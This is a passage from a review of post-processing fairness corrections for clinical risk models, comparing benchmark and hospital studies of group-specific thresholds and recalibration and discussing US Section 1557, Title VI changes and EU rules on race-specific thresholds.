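In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt conclude that the method had produced better scores, possibly because two of the training methods take 10 to 100 times as long to fit as ordinary boosted trees. That could explain the one task where one of those two methods produced the most accurate model. In the other two tasks, the most accurate model came from a method that adjusts the data and adds little computing time.

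The finding is about post-processing the best model anyone trained, so it is of limited use to a hospital that can only post-process the model it bought. If the vendor's scores are poor, retraining could still beat any choice of thresholds.

### Why good scores can be enough

The benchmark brings back the argument behind the 2016 correction. Hardt and colleagues proved that this correction is optimal when applied to the best possible risk scores, however one weighs false positives against false negatives.

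A perfect score already contains everything the inputs reveal about the outcome. Suppose 100 patients in group A each have a true risk of 30%, and a complicated fair rule uses all their lab results to flag 70 of them. Because the inputs give each patient the same 30% chance of being ill, on average 21 of the 70 will be ill, the same as if the 70 had been chosen at random. A simple rule that flags patients at random, matching the share the complicated rule flags at each score in each group, therefore has the same true and false positive rates.

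According to *Attainability and Optimality* (2022), this guarantee doesn't carry over to post-processing a model's yes/no decisions. A hospital that receives only alerts from its vendor, and not the scores behind them, therefore can't rely on it.

Real scores are never perfect, and Woodworth and colleagues' extreme examples show how badly post-processing can perform when scores are far from perfect. Cruz and Hardt found no such case. They suggest that boosted trees trained on large tabular datasets come close enough to the best possible score for the theory to hold approximately.

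### Later comparisons

Later studies mostly agree. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits fairness methods that work during training into two steps, first training a model only for performance and then adjusting its predictions to apply the fairness requirement. The two-step version matched the original methods almost exactly. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compares methods on synthetic tables with noise added to protect privacy, and finds post-processing the most effective and reliable of the three stages. Reject option classification gave the most consistent corrections and calibrated equalized odds the least consistent, much as in the seven-method comparison on health data.

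*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a less favourable result for post-processing. On a standard set of US income records, post-processing and a new training method left similar gaps in error rates between men and women, about 2 points each, but post-processing had lower accuracy (80.3% compared with 83.3%) and a lower AUC (0.84 compared with 0.90). The results table has no unprocessed models, so some of the difference may come from a better starting model. The AUC comparison is also unfair if the post-processed AUC was calculated from decisions and the other from scores.

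On clinical data, *FairSelect* (2026) concludes that no single approach suits every case.

### Choosing a fixed number of people

Public programs can often serve only a limited number of people. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four such settings, three of them with the agencies involved. In each, a model ranked the candidates and the program could act only on a fixed number at the top.

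| Setting | Predicted outcome | Places | Share with the outcome | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Neighborhood income |
| Student support, El Salvador | Not returning to school | 10,000 | 25% | Age relative to grade |
| School crowdfunding, United States | Project not fully funded | 1,000 | 24% | School poverty |

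The uncorrected models heavily favored one group. In the Kansas program, the TPR was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. To correct this, the researchers set the number of places for each group so that selecting the top-ranked people in each would equalize TPRs and fill every place. They then used the same numbers for a later cohort.

The TPRs of white and Black people became nearly equal. Results for Hispanic people, about 11% of each cohort, varied more. Precision, the share of selected candidates who had the outcome, changed by at most one percentage point in every setting, and none of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.47 to 0.84). A test on five to ten cohorts can't show that precision is unaffected, and a one-point drop on a list of 10,000 would mean 100 fewer selected students who had the outcome. Still, any loss was far smaller than many researchers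 assume, and the team says in a Carnegie Mellon University announcement that a system can be both accurate and fair.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) tested other methods in the same four settings. Removing the protected attribute or resampling the training data helped in only some settings. Choosing a fairer model from those already trained reduced precision by nearly half in the crowdfunding setting. A constrained training method slightly narrowed the gaps between groups in three settings and widened the gap in the fourth. Only methods that gave each group its own threshold worked consistently. As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison put constrained training at a disadvantage, because that method balances errors at its own cutoff and loses the balance when a program selects only the top 500.

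When a program has a fixed number of places, the correction reduces predictive performance only slightly because each change swaps two people with similar risk. Suppose a program has 500 places and two groups with 600 future cases each. With one threshold, the list includes 170 of A's cases and 111 of B's, so the TPRs are 28.3% and 18.5%. The program then moves 60 places from A to B. The 60 people who lose their places were the lowest-ranked from A on the list, and 31 of them are cases. The 60 who gain places were just below the cutoff, and 28 of them are cases. The program now finds 139 cases in each group, a TPR of 23.2%. The total number of cases found falls from 281 to 278, and precision falls from 56.2% to 55.6%.

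The first swaps reduce predictive performance very little, and later ones reduce it slightly more as the groups' cutoffs move apart. The high risk at the cutoff also helps, because each swap there moves about half a case from one group to the other. If the cutoff were at 5% risk, closing the same gap would take more than 500 swaps, and the groups' cutoffs would end up much further apart.

Rodolfa and colleagues give a similar explanation. They expect correction to reduce precision more where resources are less limited, because the cutoff is lower, and where a model predicts much worse for one group. When they varied the number of places in the Kansas program, precision was essentially the same with and without correction, so the first effect didn't appear in the range they tried.

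The small total also doesn't show who bears the loss. In the example, 31 people in group A lose help they would have received, and 28 people in group B receive it instead.

The freedom to divide places between groups is essential here. *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) used one threshold for everyone for legal reasons, chosen by weighing missed cases, false alarms and the TPR gap. If this selected more people than the program could handle, the threshold was raised until the list fit. The capacity limit set the final threshold in over 80% of the configurations, so the weight on fairness made no difference in those.

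### Sixteen generated diseases

The most consistent result for clinical risk scores comes from artificial patients. Roy and colleagues generated data on 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and repeated this three times. In each of the 48 runs, they set separate thresholds for four insurance groups to minimize the equalized odds difference while keeping at least 96% of the original accuracy. The difference fell in every run, from 0.509 to 0.224 on average. The AUC rose by 0.004, but that came from recalibrating the scores before setting the thresholds.

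The 96% floor allows a model with 80% accuracy to drop to 76.8%, a loss that AUC wouldn't show. A difference of 0.224 is still large, since the TPR or FPR of two insurance groups differs by 22 percentage points. Some of that difference may be chance, because the smallest insurance group had about 39 patients with the disease. Roy and colleagues calculate that only gaps of about 0.29 or more can be reliably detected in a group that small.

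Roy and colleagues also generated their data in a way that suits post-processing. They created a disparity by inflating some inputs for the disadvantaged group without changing its true risk. This shifts the group's scores, and a separate threshold for that group can undo much of the shift. If the records instead contained less information about one group, no threshold could supply the missing information.

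Roy and colleagues do not claim clinical validity and recommend repeating the test on real hospital records. They add that the accuracy floor worked because of the group sizes in their generated data, and that thresholds chosen using past patients' data may not help future patients.

### From census tables to hospitals

The census tasks had far more data than most hospitals do. Cruz and Hardt's one health dataset had 23,380 people for training, and its results had the widest margins of error. Post-processing still matched or beat the other methods, but Cruz and Hardt caution that scores from smaller datasets may be further from the best possible. The outcome in the health dataset was ten or more uses of medical care in a year, which is easier to record than a disease. They didn't test images or free text.

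They measured performance by accuracy, which can mislead for rare conditions. In the Boston sepsis data, a model that flagged nobody would be about 97% accurate. Their linear program accepts other weights for the two kinds of error, and the 2016 proof covers those weights, but the experiments don't show how well the result holds under them. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for a calibrated score is 0.10, and scores that are accurate enough around 0.5 may not be accurate enough around 0.10.

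Group-specific thresholds also require knowing each person's group when the decision is made. Survey respondents report their race, but Roy and colleagues note that hospital records often lack such attributes or code them poorly. A patient whose record lists the wrong group would be given that group's threshold.

Correct labels don't guarantee that post-processing will work, either. The six corrections that McConvey and colleagues tried on Ontario student records gave much weaker results than the group thresholds Rodolfa and colleagues used in El Salvador. Rodolfa and colleagues had built their own models and equalized one measure on a list of fixed length. McConvey and colleagues could change only the outputs and judged the results on three measures, which no method can satisfy all at once when the groups' success rates differ. They call it "fairness theatre" when a dashboard shows the measures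 converging while groups' errors persist or worsen.

Conditions also change faster in hospitals than in a benchmark. Cruz and Hardt split a single year's census survey at random, so they never tested the census models on a later population. Only the health-survey models were tested on later data, which came from 2016, soon after the 2015 and early 2016 training data. Rodolfa and colleagues' tests on later cohorts are stronger evidence, although Schrouff and colleagues found that an equalized odds correction failed to transfer from general to cardiac intensive care units.

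A hospital could watch for a gap that reopens, but Roy and colleagues' tests on generated data suggest this is hard. Their monitor caught 40 of 48 deliberate changes, after about 3,000 patients on average. It also raised 27 false alarms, all in one of the three rounds of generated data, so the same alarm level may not suit every hospital.

Even where all these conditions hold, the smallest possible loss of accuracy can still be large. On the income task, the most accurate model was right 82% of the time and had an equalized odds difference of 0.38. The frontier gives the minimum loss of accuracy needed to shrink that difference. The 2016 correction could therefore clearly lower performance on health data, as Dang and colleagues found, even if no other method could have closed the gaps with a smaller loss.

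Accepting a small gap between groups reduces the loss in predictive performance. In the earlier yes/no example of groups A and B, a hospital that accepted gaps of 0.05 instead of zero could stop halfway through the equalized odds correction. It would miss 10 more of A's ill patients, compared with 20 more under the full correction, and raise 40 more false alarms instead of 80. B's patients would be no worse off than under the full correction.

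## What the law says about group-specific thresholds

Group-specific thresholds did well in the large benchmarks, but they make race or sex part of the decision, so two patients with the same score can get different care. US law requires hospitals to reduce discrimination from their clinical tools, and it also bans them from treating patients differently by race. Since 2025 the federal government has put far more weight on that ban.

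### The US rule on decision support tools

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act (2010) bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation under Section 1557 with a section on "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as any tool or method, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions, which includes paper checklists as well as risk scores.

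The regulation applies to hospitals, clinics, insurers and others that receive HHS funding, which includes nearly every US hospital through Medicare or Medicaid. It usually doesn't cover vendors. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2026), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, point out that a hospital is responsible for discrimination from any tool it uses, even one built by another company.

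A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools. Since May 1, 2025, it must also make reasonable efforts to find the tools whose inputs measure a protected trait and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

Race is therefore a permitted input, but the hospital must look for problems in any tool that uses it. The same duty applies to tools that use age or sex, as most heart-risk calculators do, so removing race alone would not exempt such a calculator from review. The general ban still covers tools that use no protected trait, but the hospital has no standing duty to look for problems in them. La Cava and colleagues think this will miss many biased tools, because several of the best-known cases did not use race, including the care program that predicted cost instead of need. Adding race-specific thresholds to a race-blind model would arguably bring it under the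 duty, since race would then help decide who gets flagged.

The regulation doesn't define "reasonable efforts". It names no fairness measure, no acceptable gap and no test. In the explanation that HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) published with the 2024 rule, it listed factors it might consider:

- the organization's size and resources
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended or customized it
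- whether the developer had warned it about possible discrimination
- whether it had a process for evaluating its tools

A hospital that changes a threshold has customized the tool, so it is wise to record why. OCR can also change this guidance without formal rulemaking.

Unless the law names a fairness measure, hospitals can't be sure what counts as discrimination. When disease rates differ between groups, a hospital generally can't have both equally reliable flags and equal error rates, and a patient could call a gap in either one unfair. La Cava and colleagues argue that a duty not to discriminate assumes that a nondiscriminatory design exists, and here none does if every measure has to be equal across groups.

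The regulation also covers discrimination on any combination of traits, which few hospitals could check. La Cava and colleagues sorted 198,823 emergency department admissions in Boston into 270 groups by sex, race, age and language. Only about 65% of the groups defined by all four traits had the roughly 175 patients needed to detect a difference between outcome rates of 20% and 50%. Only a fifth were large enough to detect a difference between 40% and 50%.

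### What has changed since 2025

The section on decision support tools was still in the regulation, unchanged, on July 16, 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulation, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2026 notice lists the affected provisions, which do not include the section on tools, and confirms that the other provisions remain in force (Federal Register, 2026).

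US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, deliberately treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a neutral policy harms one group more than others. A single threshold that misses more ill Black patients than ill White patients might have a disparate impact, while setting separate thresholds by race is disparate treatment.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability in all contexts (U.S. Department of Education, 2026). The Justice Department then removed that liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs (*Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations*, Federal Register, 2025). The Department of Health and Human Services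 followed on July 23, 2026, with a rule that took effect immediately.

Until July, HHS's Title VI regulations barred hospitals from using criteria that had the effect of discriminating by race, but let them give race "special consideration" to extend a program to groups they were not serving adequately. Both rules are among the provisions HHS deleted, according to *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), a summary by LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers. The second deletion matters more for post-processing, because a hospital might have cited that permission to defend a lower threshold for an underserved group.

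In July, HHS removed the effects test from its Title VI regulations. It did not change its Section 1557 regulation, but that regulation requires hospitals to obey the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, which now lack the test. Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that Section 1557 itself follows a disparate-impact model, and its general ban on discrimination remains. It is therefore unsettled whether a hospital violates Section 1557 when a race-blind threshold serves Black patients worse. The July change did not alter the standards for sex, age or disability.

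HHS doesn't seem to have announced any enforcement action over a clinical decision tool, but it still enforces Section 1557. HHS (2026) announced in September that Duke's medical school had violated Section 1557 and Title VI in its admissions.

Patients can sue too, but under Title VI they can sue only over intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals can't enforce disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, as the National Law Review explains. A White patient who missed a follow-up call because of a race-specific threshold would therefore have a clearer Title VI claim than a Black patient whom a race-blind model missed. Courts have also allowed private suits under Section 1557, but La Cava and colleagues doubt that these can make up for weak federal enforcement.

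Hospitals also can't count on the section on tools to last. La Cava and colleagues expected any repeal to take a long time because HHS would have to publish a proposal and invite comments, but HHS changed its Title VI regulations without doing either. Those regulations rest on a different statute, so HHS might not be able to skip these steps for Section 1557. Still, the precedent makes a quick change more plausible.

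### Whether race-specific thresholds are unlawful

eCFR's *Discrimination prohibited*, which gives the Title VI regulation as it stood in June 2026, bars a funded program from treating individuals differently by race when it decides whether they qualify for a service. HHS aimed its July change at the effects provisions, and neither its announcement nor LeadingAge's list mentions this ban. A race-specific threshold for a nurse's visit after discharge fits the description closely.

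Some group-specific thresholds would be hard to defend, as lung cancer screening shows. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues applied a recommended 2% risk threshold to data from a national screening trial. It missed 44% of Hispanic patients with lung cancer, 28% of Asian patients, 13% of White patients and 10% of Black patients. To miss about 15% in every group, a clinic would need thresholds of 1.1% for Hispanic patients, 1.3% for Asian patients, 2.1% for White patients and 2.3% for Black patients. The clinic would then have to explain to a Black patient with a 2.2% risk that, because of race, they no longer qualify for a scan, while a Hispanic patient with a 1.1% risk now does.

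Supporters of race-aware corrections argue that ignoring race can also be unfair. La Cava and colleagues note that some differences in outcomes remain after accounting for every known risk factor, so reducing unequal harm may require using the protected trait directly, such as with group-specific thresholds. NHeLP, a US health law organization, defends disparate-impact rules because they let communities challenge reduced access or delayed treatment without proving intent. A hospital could also cite the Section 1557 regulation, which still allows voluntary steps to overcome conditions that limit a group's participation. But those steps must be "nondiscriminatory", so the clause doesn't settle whether a race-specific threshold qualifies.

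HHS takes the opposite view, arguing that the old effects provisions encouraged "racial balancing" by organizations trying to avoid enforcement. OCR's director, Paula Stannard, said that HHS would not push hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina strengthens HHS's position. The Court requires any racial classification to serve a compelling and measurable goal and to fit that goal closely. A hospital might meet that standard more easily than a university because it can measure missed cancers, but it would still have to explain why it needed to use race when other methods might have narrowed the gap.

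The strength of the defense depends on what the thresholds are for. If they correct a score that understates one group's risk, the hospital can argue that it treats equally sick patients alike. Thresholds that equalize true positive rates generally treat equally sick patients differently. Thresholds that correct the score are therefore easier to defend in court and have a stronger clinical case, but they may not close the gap in true positive rates.

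Sex-specific thresholds are probably safer. The Section 1557 regulation forbids treating people differently by sex when doing so causes anyone more than minimal harm. The Mississippi court struck down that provision only as it applied to gender identity. The regulation also lets a provider withhold a service the provider reasonably judges clinically inappropriate for a patient. Lowering women's threshold because the score understates their risk should be allowed under these rules. Raising men's threshold only to make the error rates match probably would not be, because some men would lose care they need.

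The table gives the likely US position of several corrections, judging from the regulations rather than from court decisions.

| Correction | Trait needed for each patient | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds by race that equalize TPRs | Race | Highest risk, because equally sick patients get different care |
| Recalibration by race | Race | Stronger medical defense, but still classifies patients by race |
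| Thresholds by sex | Sex | Lower risk if nobody loses care they need |
| Thresholds by insurance type | Insurance | Not a protected trait, but Medicare coverage depends on age and disability |
| Thresholds by X-ray view | None | Low risk |
| One lower threshold for everyone | None | Low risk, but more alerts |

New York's public hospitals corrected their readmission model by insurance type and their asthma model by race and ethnicity. The asthma correction carries much more legal risk, and the team published it before HHS changed its regulations.

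HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. So a hospital that measures a large racial gap and ignores it also takes a legal risk.

### European rules on using race to correct bias

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits hospitals and developers from processing data about health or racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of medical care. The prohibition does not cover sex or age.

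The AI Act of 2024 adds an exception that lets developers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

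These conditions suit an audit or a retraining much better than race-specific thresholds, which require the hospital to know each new patient's race for as long as it uses the model. The exception also covers developers, not hospitals that only use a system. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the developer's obligations, but it is unclear whether changing a threshold counts as a substantial modification. EU equality law also bans direct racial discrimination in health care, although member states may allow measures that compensate for disadvantage.

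Under the AI Act, medical software is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. The Act, as adopted, applies its high-risk requirements to this software from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this date to August 2, 2028, at the latest. It also proposed letting organizations that use AI systems process sensitive data to correct bias, which would help hospitals that buy their models.

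### Pressure towards the cheapest correction

A US hospital that can't retrain its model still has to reduce the risk of discrimination from it, but OCR's cost estimate allowed only one hour to review all of an organization's tools. La Cava and colleagues think that is too low by orders of magnitude, because experts took ten months to review a kidney function equation with two variables.

A hospital could quickly ask its vendor to remove race from the inputs or choose a product that never used it. La Cava and colleagues warn that the regulation may push buyers towards such tools even when they perform worse. The effect of removing race varies by model. It helped in the opioid dropout model, but a diabetes model without race understated Asian patients' risk.

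Changing a threshold costs almost as little, and a hospital that looks only at the gap may close it by raising the threshold for the better-served group. The section on tools has no explicit safeguard against this kind of levelling down. If the groups are racial, however, this change is the most likely to lead to a lawsuit, since patients lose care because of their race and nobody gains any. Race-neutral alternatives are more burdensome. A single lower threshold for everyone produces more alerts, and retraining on more data takes money and access to the model.

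La Cava and colleagues want federal officials to publish a standard guide on how often hospitals should audit their tools and which ones to audit first. Such a guide could also protect hospitals that follow it. The researchers would start with tools for conditions with known disparities, whether or not the tools use race.

No regulation described here requires a hospital to show that a correction worked. Under Section 1557, a hospital must make reasonable efforts, and OCR can order further steps if it finds discrimination. A separate federal rule makes developers of certified health software publish summaries of how they manage the risks of predictive tools, but a summary can describe a correction without giving its results. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because developers must look for bias, take steps against it and test the system against measures set in advance. But the developer chooses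 the measures, and the Act sets no maximum gap between groups.

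## How the studies measured the trade-off and why they disagree

Studies of post-processing disagree partly because they measure different things. The table compares the main cases with three further studies. In *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2024) corrected classifiers that detect mental illness from recorded video interviews. In *FairPOT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) adjusted risk scores for autism. In *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026) corrected a model that detects stigmatizing language in hospital notes, comparing notes about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients with notes about all other patients.

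| Study | Data | Correction | Performance | Gap | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020 | Four public programs with 500 to 10,000 places | Group thresholds, fixed places | Precision changed by at most 1 point | TPRs nearly equal | Later cohorts |
| Thompson's team, 2021 | 1,000 and 53,974 hospital records | Recalibration | Other error rates barely changed | Gap in missed cases closed | Past records |
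| Foryciarz's team, 2022 | 25,619 people | Recalibration by group | Actual risk at a score of 7.5%: 6.3% → 7.6% | Spread in missed cases nearly doubled | Held-out records |
| Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2022 | Chest X-rays, about 1,000 for tuning | Equalized odds | Balanced accuracy 0.73 → 0.70 | TPR gap 0.14 → about 0 | 20 random splits |
| Cruz and Hardt, 2023 | Up to 2.3 million records per task | Group thresholds | Accuracy at least matched other methods | Equalized odds difference, any size down to 0 | Held-out records; later data for the health task |
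| Soltan and Washington, 2024 | 367 test images from 41 patients | Equalized odds | Loss rose in 7 of 8 models | TPR gap narrowed in all 8, if two columns are swapped | Held-out images |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2024 | 73 people | Equalized odds | F1 fell by 0.06 | Equalized odds ratio rose | Repeated cross-validation |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | Eight datasets, four medical | Seven methods | Balanced accuracy unchanged to much lower | TPR gap smaller with five methods | Cross-validation |
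| Mackin and colleagues, 2025 | Two commercial models | Group thresholds | Accuracy fell by less than 10% | Gaps in missed cases under 5 points | Past records |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 43,945 autism records, three other datasets | Aligning part of one group's scores | AUC slightly lower or higher | Cross-group AUC gap smaller | Held-out records |
| Roy and colleagues, 2026 | 12,000 generated patients per disease | Recalibration, then group thresholds | AUC rose by 0.004 | Equalized odds difference 0.509 → 0.224 | Generated patients |
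| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | 366,825 treatment episodes | Group thresholds | Accuracy 62.6% → 62.4% (dropout, boosted trees) | FPR gap 26.8 → 1.4 points | Ten runs on the same data |
| Xue and colleagues, 2026 | 754 hospital notes | Group thresholds | Accuracy 82.8% → 83.4% | FPR gap 15.8 → 6.7 points | 151 held-out notes |
| *FairSelect*, 2026 | 11,160 patients | Single methods of every kind | AUC fell by 0.011 on average | Equalized odds difference rose by 0.072 on average | 2,383 later patients in other states |

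### AUC before and after a correction

Few clinical studies report the AUC before and after a change to a model's outputs. Three in the table do, but none gives a clean estimate of the AUC lost. Roy and colleagues used generated patient data, and *FairSelect* averages the results of output corrections with those of methods that change the data or the training. Liu and colleagues come closest, because they used real clinical records and changed only the scores in their main experiment, but they publish the trade-off as curves without the underlying numbers.

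The FairPOT method targets the cross-group gap that Kallus and Zhou defined. In the autism data, 3.1% of male patients and 1.0% of female patients had a diagnosis. The original scores put female patients with autism at a disadvantage in comparisons with male patients.

FairPOT matches patients by rank within their own group. The female patient at the 95th percentile of female scores gets the score of the male patient at the 95th percentile of male scores. A hospital can apply this to all female patients or only to the top scorers, such as the highest fifth. Raising the top scores keeps female patients in the same order, so only their ranking relative to male patients changes.

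The effect on the pooled AUC depends on how accurate the original scores were. Suppose the female patient's score of 2% and the male patient's score of 6% were both accurate. FairPOT then ranks her level with patients three times as likely to have autism, which tends to lower the AUC because ranking people by their true risk gives the highest AUC possible. If her score had understated her risk, the same change could raise the AUC. This would explain why Liu and colleagues report slight losses in some settings and gains in others.

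The FairPOT study compared FairPOT with three earlier corrections on four datasets. On the autism data, a method that gives both groups identical score distributions reached a smaller gap than FairPOT but lowered the AUC substantially. FairPOT gave a better trade-off on the other datasets, but part of that advantage comes from how the settings were selected. The study tried eleven, from changing no scores to changing all of one group's, and used the test data to select the best combinations of AUC and gap. Changing no scores is always an option, so the resulting curve can never look worse than doing nothing. Some other settings both lowered the AUC and widened the gap, and a hospital could choose one of them because it has to pick a setting before it sees next year's patients.

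Liu and colleagues also measured AUC among only the top tenth of autism scores, since screening programs act on the patients at highest risk. By this measure, both performance and fairness improved on the original model across almost the whole curve. However, before the correction, they had trained a new neural network that took the original score as an extra input. This alone raised the partial AUC from 0.633 to 0.749, so retraining accounted for much of the gain.

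The clearest report of AUC falling while gaps grew is *FairSelect*, a toolkit of twelve methods for use before, during or after training. Its test case was predicting two-year stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Only 22.3% of the runs that used a single method reduced the equalized odds difference between groups defined by race and sex. When runs combined methods from several stages, that share rose only to 26.2%, and the average AUC loss grew to 0.048.

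A change in the patient population may explain some of this. From the development data to the test data, the stroke rate rose from 7.1% to 14.8% and the share of Black patients from 9% to 28%. On synthetic data built to contain the kind of bias each method targets, single methods narrowed the difference by 0.018 on average and barely reduced AUC.

The stroke results should also be read with some caution. One uncorrected model has an equalized odds difference of 1.000, which means one group's rate was 0 and another's was 1. That is hard to explain unless some rates were based on very few patients. Another model's difference reportedly fell by 0.362 from 0.174, which is impossible because the difference can't go below zero.

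### Performance and gaps that don't mean the same thing

A study that changes only thresholds but reports a lower AUC has compared the AUC of the scores with the AUC of the decisions, which overstates the loss. AUC can also miss changes that matter. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults* (2026), Platt scaling improved overall calibration but widened the calibration differences between groups. No AUC could have changed, because Platt scaling passes every patient's score through the same rising curve, which keeps all patients in the same order.

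An AUC gap can also reflect differences between patient groups rather than a fault in the model. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (2026) examined two opioid prediction models with a higher AUC for Black patients than for White patients, although the difference was statistically significant for only one. Predicted risk varied more among the Black patients, and a wider spread of risk makes patients easier to rank. When the researchers selected White patients who resembled the Black patients, the AUC for White patients rose to a similar level. A correction that closed such a gap would adjust the model for a difference between the groups of patients.

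Whether a gap in error rates appears to shrink can also depend on whether a study reports it as a difference or a ratio. Jiang and colleagues divided the lowest group's true positive rate by the highest group's, did the same for false positive rates, and reported the smaller ratio, so 1 means equal rates. Suppose a correction raises two groups' false positive rates from 2% and 4% to 40% and 60%. The ratio improves from 0.50 to 0.67, but the difference grows from 2 to 20 percentage points.

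Corrections with the same name can also differ. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in AI-Driven Cardiovascular Imaging for Fairer Diagnostics* (2024) reports that equalized odds post-processing narrowed the gaps in both false positives and missed cases. The method it describes multiplies one group's scores by a constant and keeps the threshold at 0.5. With a constant of 0.8, this is the same as raising the group's threshold to 0.625. One constant can usually match the true positive rate or the false positive rate between groups, but not both, so this correction is weaker than the 2016 method of the same name.

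A study may also report a gap that its method did not target, as Dang and colleagues did with calibrated equalized odds.

### Few patients and many runs

In their mental health study, Jiang and colleagues had 73 participants, 51 of whom had a mental health condition. They set thresholds with Fairlearn and repeated five-fold cross-validation 100 times. Equalized odds ratios rose for sex, race, age and education, even for attributes not used in a given correction, and F1 fell by 0.06 on average. Both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the repeated runs reused the same 73 participants, so they can add little information.

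Repeating the split 100 times averages out the variation from which participants landed in which fold, but not the variation from which 73 people took part, because every run reuses the same people. All the false positive rates (FPRs) came from the same 22 healthy participants, about seven in each of three racial groups, so one person can shift a group's FPR by about 14 percentage points.

A fairer ratio could also come from flagging more people. Since 70% of the participants had a condition, a rule that flagged everyone would be 70% accurate and have equal error rates across groups. Its F1, averaged over the two classes, would be only 0.41. The corrections rarely went that far, since the average loss was 0.06. But flagging somewhat more people would fit the results, including the narrower gaps for attributes that a correction ignored.

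The study by Xue and colleagues had a proper held-out test, but its main result, a 9-point fall in the gap between the groups' false positive rates, rests on changes to three notes. The published rates imply that the model wrongly flagged 7 of 27 notes about gender-expansive patients and 6 of 59 other notes before the correction, and 5 and 7 after it.

The paper also reports that the TPR gap fell from 7.2 points to almost nothing, which is inconsistent with these counts. Fewer false alarms in the gender-expansive group imply a higher threshold there, which can only reduce the number of stigmatizing notes the model finds in that group, while the lower threshold in the other group can only increase the number found there. The gender-expansive group already had the lower TPR, so the gap should have stayed the same or widened.

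Other studies have even less data on some of the groups they compare. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* (2026) tuned thresholds by age, sex and education and tested them on 126 people, four of whom were 80 or older. *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making* (2024) found that different threshold corrections equalized error rates for the oldest patients and across types of insurance, but none did so for Native American patients. Possible reasons include too few Native American patients and a score that ranks them poorly.

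Repeated runs are more useful when they show how far one hospital's result might be from the average, as the 20 random splits of the X-ray data did.

### The starting model and the number of places

A weak model can have small gaps because it ranks everyone badly. In the autism data, a random forest had an AUC of only 0.63 and a cross-group gap of about 0.01, and most of the corrections that Liu and colleagues tried made the gap worse. Their boosted trees had an AUC of 0.77 and left more room to reduce the gap.

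The starting gap matters in the same way in *FairSelect*. Multiaccuracy boost produced the smallest equalized odds difference of any single method there and left the AUC unchanged, whereas in the seven-method comparison it was one of the most damaging methods on medical data. But the *FairSelect* result came from a random forest whose difference was already 0.063, the smallest of the seven uncorrected models. Success rates that count every run equally, including runs on models with almost no gap, will understate how much a correction can reduce a large gap.

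A fairness correction also appears to reduce accuracy less when it is compared with a threshold of 0.5 than with the most accurate thresholds. Xue and colleagues tested each language model with a threshold of 0.5, the most accurate thresholds and the fairest thresholds. For BERT, the most accurate thresholds raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.1% and widened the FPR gap from 43.4 to 45.1 points. The choice of baseline threshold also helps explain the conflicting results for reject option classification.

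A fixed number of places also limits how much predictive performance a correction can lose. Rodolfa and colleagues filled the same number of places before and after correction, and precision hardly changed. Wang and colleagues had no such limit, so their correction could greatly increase the number of patients predicted to stay in treatment, and accuracy fell by about three points. The Rodolfa result doesn't show that the Wang correction was badly designed, because a clinic with a fixed number of places could not have made that change.

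### What reviews count as success

Success rates vary widely. Gadhoumi and colleagues found that 30 of 35 studies reported a reduction in bias, but only about a fifth of the single-method runs in *FairSelect* reduced the equalized odds difference.

Much of the difference arises because Gadhoumi and colleagues counted studies and accepted each team's own judgment of whether its method worked, while *FairSelect* counted every run. A team that tries several methods and models can report the one that worked. If each run had a 22.3% chance of success and the runs were independent, a team that tried eight would have an 87% chance of at least one success. Real runs are not independent, but the calculation shows that both figures can be accurate. Gadhoumi and colleagues also suspect that journals publish fewer failures.

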